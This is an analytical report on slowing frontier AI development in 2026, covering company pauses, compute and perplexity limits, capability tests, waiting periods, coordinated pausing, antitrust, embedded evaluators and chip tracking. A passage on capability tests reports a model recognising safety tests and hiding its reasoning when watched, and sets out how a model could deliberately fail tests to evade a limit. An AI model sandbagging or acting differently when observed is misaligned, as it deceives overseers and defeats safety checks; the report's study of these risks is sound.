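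Its competitors kept releasing models in the meantime. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after the internet incident, and Google began rolling out its Gemini 4 models in mid-October. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches.

In its November essay, OpenAI complains that the pause hurt it competitively, but it gives neither a figure for the harm nor the length of the pause. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others. OpenAI therefore does not seem to have lost much ground to Anthropic in the quarter when it paused. This isn't strong evidence that pauses do little competitive harm, because sales in one quarter mostly depend on models trained earlier. The harm from delaying a model would appear later, when customers compare it with newer ones.

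### Anthropic delays its next model

In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to improve protection against theft. It warned that such delays could reduce revenue and leave it behind competitors. Amodei's essay announcing the six-week delay followed on 30 November.

Tech Trenches infers that the filing and the essay describe the same delay. This is plausible, since Anthropic could have decided in October to postpone a run planned for November. The company postponed a run that had not begun, although some reports called it a pause in training.

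Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the original date, an objection Tech Trenches also raises. The prospectus makes the account more credible, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. But investors had little way to judge whether six weeks was a sacrifice or an ordinary change of schedule.

Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay did not affect the models already on sale, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). Smaller research runs also continued. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei expected these runs to make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. If they recovered two of the six weeks, for example, the delay would set Anthropic back by four.

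Freedom Bunker reports that the company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. The company would wait 14 days before using such a model for research on more capable successors, and would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic's share price rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made the news. An index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy it, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. Tech Trenches concludes only that investors did not treat the six-week delay as a cost.

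### Where the people and computers went

Anthropic's delay is the best documented case of work moving from one area to another. The company had already transferred dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, so those moved are a small part of the company, but they may be a large part of the teams that make its models more capable.

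Anthropic reported that it had found and repaired more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and it set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Claude is helping to write replacements for software the company used to get from outsiders. This supports the argument that existing models can do protective work while a company waits to train the next one.

But it is unclear whether the delay caused the transfers. Anthropic postponed training to improve security and alignment, so the transfers may have helped cause the delay. A company that reluctantly obeyed an outside limit might instead assign the same people to the most profitable work still allowed.

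Anthropic's new work to improve its training data and reinforcement-learning environments is meant to make its models better aligned, but it may also make them more capable. The company is also assessing whether important new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training, which could keep some advances out of its next model.

It is less clear how Anthropic used the computing power it had planned for pretraining. Smaller research runs probably used some of it, and customers could have used some. If computing power behaves like the fixed budget in the contest over two prizes, delaying pretraining would shift nearly all of it to such uses. The staff transfers don't show whether this happened, because a company can move its researchers to safety work while still using its chips to serve customers.

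To measure displacement, a researcher would need to know how a company divided its staff and computing power before and after a limit, and what a similar company did without one. If the share of researchers working on safety rose from 10% to 16% at a company that paused, and from 10% to 14% at one that didn't, only 2 of the 6 percentage points could plausibly be due to the pause. Neither the companies' statements nor the press reports contain such a comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic would be a poor pair to compare, because both held back during the same few months and both had recently had security incidents.

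The year offers no test of emboldening, because there was no agreement for rivals to trust.

### Whether rivals followed

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic presented a pause as a response to the other's. OpenAI stopped after security failures, while Amodei described the delay in November as a voluntary step towards a higher standard. A few hours after his essay appeared, Altman and Brockman called for common limits but did not announce a new pause. They complained that OpenAI was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". If so, a company willing to match its rivals' standards might not know what those standards were.

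Companies have copied each other in other ways. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that after Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators access like that of its employees, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post by thezvi that includes his account, accepts that this happens but doubts that the practices it spreads are nearly good enough.

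Such practices can help a company recruit staff without giving up its lead, whereas a pause gives its competitors time to catch up. Other companies will therefore probably copy the practices more readily than they would a pause, so the practices' success is weak evidence of whether a rival would join a slowdown.

Google released four Gemini 4 models by 18 November, although Hassabis had endorsed the direction of Amodei's proposal. All four came out before Amodei announced the delay, and the last appeared only about three weeks after Anthropic had disclosed one in its prospectus. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the prospectus notes that training a frontier model can take weeks or months. Google had probably started most of this work before it could have known about the delay. Its releases show that the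 frontier kept advancing despite Anthropic's restraint, but they don't show that Google sped up to take advantage of it.

A longer slowdown might affect Chinese developers differently, because they learn from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind American companies and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. The benefits of following include distillation, published research, stolen secrets and methods that the leaders have already shown to work.

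These estimates suggest that the form of a slowdown matters. If American companies kept new models to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less progress to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American companies' computing power or automated research would shrink their lead more, though ChinaTalk doubts that it would disappear. Both estimates concern a slowdown across the American industry, whereas when Anthropic alone holds back, a Chinese developer can still learn from Google.

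Some people want a much larger pause, partly to find out whether China would respond. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. Anthropic's delay is too small to test that plan because it covers one company for six weeks, and it was not yet over in early December 2026.

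## Choosing what to limit so that work does not go around it

Anthropic's delay held back one stage of training but left the company's researchers and chips free for other work. A shared limit would have the same weakness unless its designers chose carefully what to limit. They could base it on the computing power used in training, how well a model predicts text, or how it performs on tests for dangerous abilities, or they could make developers wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

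### Computing power

Before a model exists, both its developer and an inspector can work out how much computation its training will need. Scher and colleagues base the main limit in their draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, on this amount. The agreement would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

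The upper threshold is strict. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so nobody could lawfully train either again. Leading models in 2026 take about a thousand times the computing power the threshold allows. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the threshold too high would do enormous harm.

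Their threshold counts all training, so a developer could not escape it by moving work from pretraining to post-training. The developer could still give a finished model more computing time for each answer. Better algorithms would also reduce the computing needed for training. At the threefold yearly improvement assumed earlier, a model as capable as today's leaders could be trained within the threshold in about 6.3 years. A single discovery can shorten that time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

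The draft forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) outside a monitored facility, so that developers cannot hide a large run on many small groups of chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. One hidden group would therefore be slow to break the upper limit, but it could quickly do work that the agreement is meant to monitor.

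A moderate cap would hurt developers less than it seems to, but for the same reason it would do little to slow them down. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its computing power loses proportionately less ground. With algorithms improving threefold each year, a developer that halved its training compute would lose only about seven and a half months of progress.

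A rule can also use computing power to determine which developers it covers, without limiting how large a model they may build. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The start-up in David Sacks's objection, which adapts a freely available model, would be exempt. Anthropic wants a review of these figures at least once a year and an eventual change to thresholds based on capability, because it expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time.

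Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, object to treating computing power as a measure of risk at all. They argue that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large one, so rules should depend on how people use a model. This approach makes sense for a faulty medical tool, but it offers less protection against a model that escapes its developer's control before anyone has put it to use.

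Computing power predicts ability fairly well while training methods stay the same. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) kept the ratio of training text to model size fixed and found that a simple formula could predict results on several popular benchmarks from the computing power used in training. A regulator might use such a formula to judge a planned training run. But the formula would need refitting whenever developers changed their methods, and popular benchmarks do not measure dangerous abilities.

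### Pretraining error

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki asked developers to agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Perplexity reflects better pretraining algorithms as well as larger computers.

A language model divides text into tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words. Pretraining teaches it to give every possible next token a probability. To score the model, a developer takes text that the model has not seen and records the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average over all N tokens:

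L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower figure means better predictions, and a model that was always certain and always right would score 0. The table gives OpenAI's figures and the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that each implies for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
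|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

These small differences multiply over a long text. A model that scores 0.76 gives a 100-token passage a probability almost ten billion times as high as a model that scores 0.99 does.

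Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. He does not know what they will be, and he thinks companies may not be testing for them yet. His main argument for using perplexity is that testers can look only for abilities that somebody has thought of. He would have developers stop at an agreed score until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to continue, for example with a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

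He also sees a particular danger in AI that does research on pretraining. OpenAI's models went quickly from failing at open problems in mathematics to solving one after another, and he thinks a similarly rapid series of discoveries about pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. A limit on perplexity would apply whether people or AI systems made the discoveries.

Earlier research gives the idea some support. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes performed about equally well on downstream tasks if they had reached the same pretraining error. Some abilities appeared only once the error fell below a certain level. But those models shared the same training data, tokenization and basic design, whereas rival companies' models differ in all three.

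The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the fall in perplexity necessarily caused the jump in mathematics, because much else about the models was improving at the same time. Even if it did, nobody predicted which ability would arrive at which score. A limit of 0.70 would therefore keep developers away from unknown abilities, which is harder to negotiate than a ban on a specific kind of attack.

Pachocki names four weaknesses in his own measure:

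- Comparison: companies use different training data and test their models on different texts.
- Relevance: a perplexity score does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- Other progress: step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.
- Unknown floor: some text is impossible to predict, so the score cannot fall to 0, and nobody knows how low it can go.

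Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to tell how large an improvement is. Suppose a model's error falls from 0.76 to 0.68. That eliminates half of the reducible error if the floor is 0.60, but 22% if it is 0.40. Pachocki expects small gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so a limit set near the floor would have to be more precise.

### Comparing different tokenizers

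Companies also use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. This lowers its models' error per token, because a short piece of a word is often easy to guess. After "ele", for example, a model can predict "phant" with fairly high confidence.

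An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Two models read the same text of 1,000 bytes, the units in which computers store text:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 350 |
| Error per token | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Total error | 190 | 210 |
| Error per byte | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Model A predicts the text as a whole better than model B, but a limit of 0.70 per token would forbid B and allow A because B scores better per token.

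A's developer could cheat by switching to longer tokens. If the text then took only 200 tokens and the total error stayed at 190, the score would rise to 0.95. A would then look weaker than GPT-4, although its predictions were no worse than before.

Several OpenAI employees answered objections like Davidmanheim's by saying that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was not hard. They are right about the arithmetic, since dividing the total error by the number of bytes removes the problem in the example. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, suggested such a measure, bits per byte. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, he also reported a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, which is close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission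 to use its test data.

Most rivals could not do this. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of its own code. Models are unlikely to have seen a private text, but a company that trains its models on less code would score worse on it without necessarily having a weaker model overall. A common limit would need a varied test set that no developer controlled. Anthropic had published no comparable figures by early December, and Mowshowitz thinks American securities law may have prevented it from doing so in the weeks after its stock market listing.

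### What a perplexity limit leaves free

The largest gap is post-training. OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Thezvi concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, OpenAI could apparently still have built something close to GPT-5.2. This shows how far a developer could have got with post-training, but not how much work a limit would have moved there, since no such agreement existed. In the contest over two prizes, a cap slowed rivals least when the permitted work was nearly as useful as the forbidden work, and post-training seems to have been that useful for almost three years.

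A limit would restrict OpenAI more today because its pretraining has improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the apparent acceleration may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. The company acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on, and it may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems explain the acceleration.

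Post-training may also be enough to keep AI advancing under a limit on pre-training. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, examine a simple version of the proposal in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think post-training alone could plausibly turn existing base models into superhuman AI researchers. Those systems could then probably build still smarter ones without breaking the limit.

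They also warn that perplexity is easy to manipulate. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give that letter a probability of zero. An auditor would notice this, but a developer could be more subtle. If one type of token makes up 1% of the test, and the developer makes the model a thousand times less likely to predict it, the average error rises by 0.01 × ln 1000, or about 0.07. A model that would have scored 0.69 would then score 0.76.

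Under a perplexity limit, companies would want their base models to look worse than they are, whereas testers are used to watching for companies that make their models look better. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give a suspicious model extra training to bring out any abilities its developer has hidden. But it may be unclear what counts as cheating. A company could have good reasons for training a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, and either method might make the model's perplexity score misleading.

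While a limit is in force, developers could keep discovering better pretraining algorithms without using them. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang. A rival could steal the unused discoveries, and a company that left the agreement could use them to catch up quickly. If algorithms improved threefold each year, every developer could get about 1.7 times as much from its computers when a six-month limit ended, so breakout time would shrink even if they had all complied.

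But almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. A slowdown does more harm than good only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Governments could avoid a sudden jump by lifting the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit "would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals". They would favor it much more if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

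### Tests for dangerous abilities

A capability test measures what a model can do, regardless of how its developer built it. Testers can give the model as much time for each answer as a determined attacker would. A test can therefore detect capabilities that developers gain in ways that limits on computing power and perplexity don't restrict.

In June 2026, Amodei argued that frontier models should have to pass technical tests, as aircraft do under the US Federal Aviation Administration. According to The Decoder, the tests would cover the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Qualified outsiders would run the tests, and a government agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

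Companies could still compete on dangerous abilities outside the list. Experts in London discussed large-scale persuasion, for example, but it is not among Anthropic's four areas. Lawmakers can add an area once they recognise the danger, but by then several companies may already have products that depend on the ability.

Tests also come late, because a developer has to train at least part of a model before anyone can test it. Scher and colleagues therefore prefer to stop earlier. They argue that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as what developers train, which requires more intrusive checks. Testing at intervals during training would help, although an ability might appear between tests.

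A model may distort the results of its own safety tests. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing its safety. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it somebody was reading. She concludes that good behaviour in a test no longer shows whether a model is safe.

A model could defeat a capability limit if it both recognised tests and deliberately failed them. Suppose an agreement forbids any model that succeeds at a simulated attack more than 20% of the time. A model that could succeed 30% of the time, but recognised half of the tests and deliberately failed them, would score only 15%. Its developer might not know anything was wrong, and would have little commercial reason to find out.

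Even a sound test achieves little if nobody has to act on the result. Thezvi notes that the major companies already test their models before release, and outside testing does not by itself give the tests "any teeth". Amodei's proposal goes further by letting an agency block training or internal use as well as release. The agency would still have to make that decision while a company was losing money and disputing the result.

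### A wait before a model helps build the next

Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve its successors. This is meant to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and would give human researchers time to study the new model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the responsible agency could extend the wait.

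Anthropic's own 14-day wait starts when a model finishes training and applies only to models that advance the frontier. During the wait, staff may use a model for security and safety research if the company finds it safe for internal use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that METR had found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

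A fixed wait matters more as AI research gets faster. Suppose that each generation depends on the one before, and that no useful work happens during the wait. The number of generations in a year would then be:

| Days of work per generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 12 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 73 | 19 | 3.8 |

At today's pace, a 14-day wait would barely slow a company down. If AI cut the work on each generation to five days, the same wait would prevent almost three-quarters of new generations but still allow 19 a year. A 90-day wait would never allow more than about four a year. A wait would therefore do more to prevent runaway self-improvement, which is why Amodei wants one, than to slow ordinary competition.

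A company that could build only four generations of models a year would respond by putting more computing power and more new ideas into each. The wait between generations limits how often models improve their successors, but not how large each improvement is. Researchers could also keep working with older models, and rivals could compete freely on training, products and price.

The simplest way to cheat would be to describe an advance as something else. A company could divide one large improvement into several updates, each too small to trigger a wait. It could declare a model finished to start the waiting period, then keep training it. The exception for safety research is valuable, but alignment work can also make a model more useful, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. If the rule covered only a developer's own research, a rival might buy access to a newly released model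 and use it at once.

### Which limits work together

Capability tests could in principle restrict every route to a more capable model, while each of the other limits leaves at least one open. The table assumes that a cap on computing power counts all training and that capability tests are accurate and cover the dangerous ability:

| Route to a more capable model | Cap on training compute | Perplexity limit | Capability tests | Waiting period |
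|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining run | Restricts | Restricts | Restrict | Leaves free |
| More post-training | Restricts | Leaves free | Restrict | Leaves free |
| Better algorithms | Leaves free | Restricts in part | Restrict | Slows |
| More computing time per answer | Leaves free | Leaves free | Restrict | Leaves free |
| New models that help with AI research | Leaves free | Leaves free | Restrict | Slows |

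Capability tests have the widest reach but are the easiest to get wrong. A cap on computing power has large gaps, but people can count the computing power before training starts. The two work well together because the cap provides some protection if a test fails, and the tests may detect a dangerous model that a better algorithm has made possible within the cap. A waiting period then gives testers time to examine the new model before it speeds up research.

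Perplexity adds the least as a limit, because developers could still make large gains through post-training. It would be more useful as a warning. If developers had to report their error per byte on the same text, regulators could treat a sudden fall as a sign that pretraining had improved and that they should test sooner or lower the cap on computing power. A company would still have a motive to hide the fall, but a weaker one than if regulators could stop a training run because of its score.

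None of this restrains research on algorithms for long. The AI policy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it crucial to limit AI research as a whole, rather than particular training runs or models. He prefers caps on computing power and, after those, delays in deployment. A cap on the total computing power a company uses for research would slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need chips to test ideas. The company could use its other chips to serve customers, so much of the displaced effort would go into harmless competition. But it could quickly switch those chips back to research if the agreement failed.

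Scher and colleagues would block more ways around the limits by prohibiting research that makes general AI models more capable or the agreement harder to verify. Developers could do medium-sized training runs only with approved methods, perhaps chosen from a published list, so they could not test new algorithms in those runs. The restrictions might later extend to other approaches to AI that need far less computing power.

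The draft exempts safe AI built for a particular application, such as self-driving cars, and people could keep using existing models. A hospital could probably train a small model to read scans and keep using an existing general model to write letters. But no company could build a better general model to help discover medicines, and a university would need approval for a medium-sized training run even if its purpose was harmless. It would also be hard to separate general research from narrow research, since a method that improves a translation model may also improve a chatbot.

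Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They also accept that their agreement would give up useful abilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking sensitive information, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think a race to superintelligence would also create more opportunities for such abuse than the agreement would, because it could leave a handful of people in control of the technology.

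The drawbacks of limits matter more to people who are less sure of the danger. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, warn that slowing AI could delay cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour. They want the United States to start with preparations that would do little harm if the risks proved exaggerated. Reporting perplexity, building better tests and trying out short waits would qualify, but a worldwide ban on some kinds of research would not.

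How much to restrict depends largely on how long the limit has to last. If algorithms improve at the same rate of threefold a year, a developer under a fixed cap on computing power would gain modestly in six months, but after ten years it could do as much with its computers as it once could with about 59,000 times the computing power. For a slowdown of several months, a cap on computing power, capability tests and a waiting period could close most of the important routes around the limit while leaving nearly all harmless work alone. The halt that Scher and colleagues have in mind could last decades, so it would have to restrict research as well.

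## Checking compliance and answering small violations

Developers will keep to even a well-chosen limit only if they can find out whether their rivals are doing the same and know what will happen when somebody cheats. Companies can let auditors check, but a state that lets a rival inspect its data centres may give away secrets or help the rival plan an attack.

### How companies could pause together

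Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a paper from 2023, propose that a dangerous discovery at one company should stop similar work at all of them. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers examine frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, and publishes no related research.
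3. The other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold, which may need to be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Companies would also restrict access to similar models already on sale. They cannot do this with a model whose weights they have published, so they would have to stop publishing the weights of frontier models.

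Alaga and Schuett do not specify how alike two models must be to count as similar. They also relay advice that developers should plan in advance which other projects will use the idle computers. The scheme therefore includes some shift of effort to other projects, and under a narrow definition of "similar", a company could use those computers to reach the same ability by another method.

The scheme comes in four versions:

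| | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside testers | Nobody, though the public can apply pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
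| Required pausing | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 came closest to the voluntary version.

Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor particularly promising, because every company would face the same tests and the auditor could see, at least to some extent, whether each had paused. Companies may hesitate to trust one organisation with a decision that could cost them billions of dollars. But if each company had its own auditor, a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

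Under a pausing agreement, a company could also pay the penalty and carry on. If the penalty were $500 million and launching first were worth $2 billion, breaking the agreement would be profitable unless the damage to the company's reputation cost it at least another $1.5 billion.

### The problem with competition law

When competitors agree to pause, they agree to produce less, and competition law exists largely to prevent such agreements. In June 2026, after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that American antitrust law might be an obstacle.

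A safety purpose does not automatically protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public. AI companies could answer that they were agreeing on a safety standard and leaving prices alone, and courts often accept such standards. But a pause restricts output much more directly than a standard for testing electrical plugs does.

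Alaga and Schuett suggest that each company could instead sign a separate contract with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They imagine that this would avoid the problem, though they stress that they are not antitrust experts. They may be too optimistic, because American courts can treat separate contracts with a common middleman as a single conspiracy if each company signs on the understanding that its rivals will too, and a coordinated pause depends on that understanding.

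Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety, ABC News reported. A company doesn't need an exemption for anything it does alone, including adopting a rival's safety test. The legal risk arises when companies agree to hold back together. Congress could remove that risk by granting an exemption, as lawmakers have done in other industries, or by requiring companies to pause. Companies that obey a statute have not made an agreement with each other, and American law generally lets competitors lobby together for such a statute.

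### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor who sees only a finished model may find problems too late. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testing the final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model.

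Amodei and Altman therefore promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic began with METR in October. It gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

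Other evaluators work under tighter limits. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will study whether training encourages models to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. Apollo may publicly describe the limits on its work.

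The limits on the assessors' access are considerable. Apollo's staff must inform OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees it has not approved in advance. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a critic points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

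Embedded evaluators can check much of what a shared limit would depend on, including whether a company runs its tests honestly and what it does with a model before release. Anthropic doesn't let evaluators see model architecture, which would be a serious gap under a limit on pretraining because an evaluator might be unable to tell why a new model was better. The companies also choose their own evaluators, so an organisation that hopes to be invited back next year has a reason to be lenient, even if it holds no shares in the company.

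METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. It grew out of ARC Evals, which Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 was the only organisation that could serve as a mutual auditor. But METR does not have the powers they had in mind. Neither company is known to have given it the power to order a pause, or to have promised to stop if METR finds a dangerous ability in the other's models.

### The White House accord

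Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, companies agreed to four layers of control:

- Technical controls to monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to keep them from hacking into systems unintentionally.
- An internal team to check that the controls work and see that the company fixes any problems.
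- An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee them and receive both sets of reports.

The six signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

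No court can enforce the one-page accord, because the companies signed it as a voluntary commitment and Congress did not pass it into law. It also provides no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could comply and produce results that nobody can compare. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which governments might later turn into law.

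A broken promise could still have legal consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission has sued companies that misled customers about their privacy practices, and it might try to do the same when companies mislead customers about safety. If a company wrote the accord's controls into the framework it publishes under California law, that law would also require the company to follow them.

The accord's larger weakness is that it covers how companies check their models but sets no limit on how capable a model may be. A company could satisfy all four layers while building the most dangerous model in the world, as long as its controls worked as intended. The accord could help verify compliance with a red line if the companies agreed on one.

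OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Altman had promised such access more than two weeks before anyone signed, so the accord probably did not cause the change.

### What chip tracking reveals

Governments are unlikely to let a rival's auditors work inside their leading AI companies. Most proposals for checking an agreement between states therefore start with chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make. A register could record each advanced chip's serial number, owner and location. Inspectors could compare the register with the makers' sales records and visit data centres to count the chips.

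A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip can be at most 150 × t kilometres away, because the signal travels both ways. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of it, so it cannot be in Shanghai. Its owner can slow the reply down but not speed it up. The method fails if the owner extracts the key and gives it to another device near the server.

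Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed optional software for checking the location of its chips. Smugglers would not install it, so the method would have to be compulsory to catch them.

A stricter limit needs a more complete chip register. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and the register misses 2% of them. The 20,000 missing chips could exceed the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours. They would need about 19 months to train a model with 10²⁷ operations, like today's leading ones. A register with small gaps could therefore be adequate for a limit near today's frontier, but not for a very strict one.

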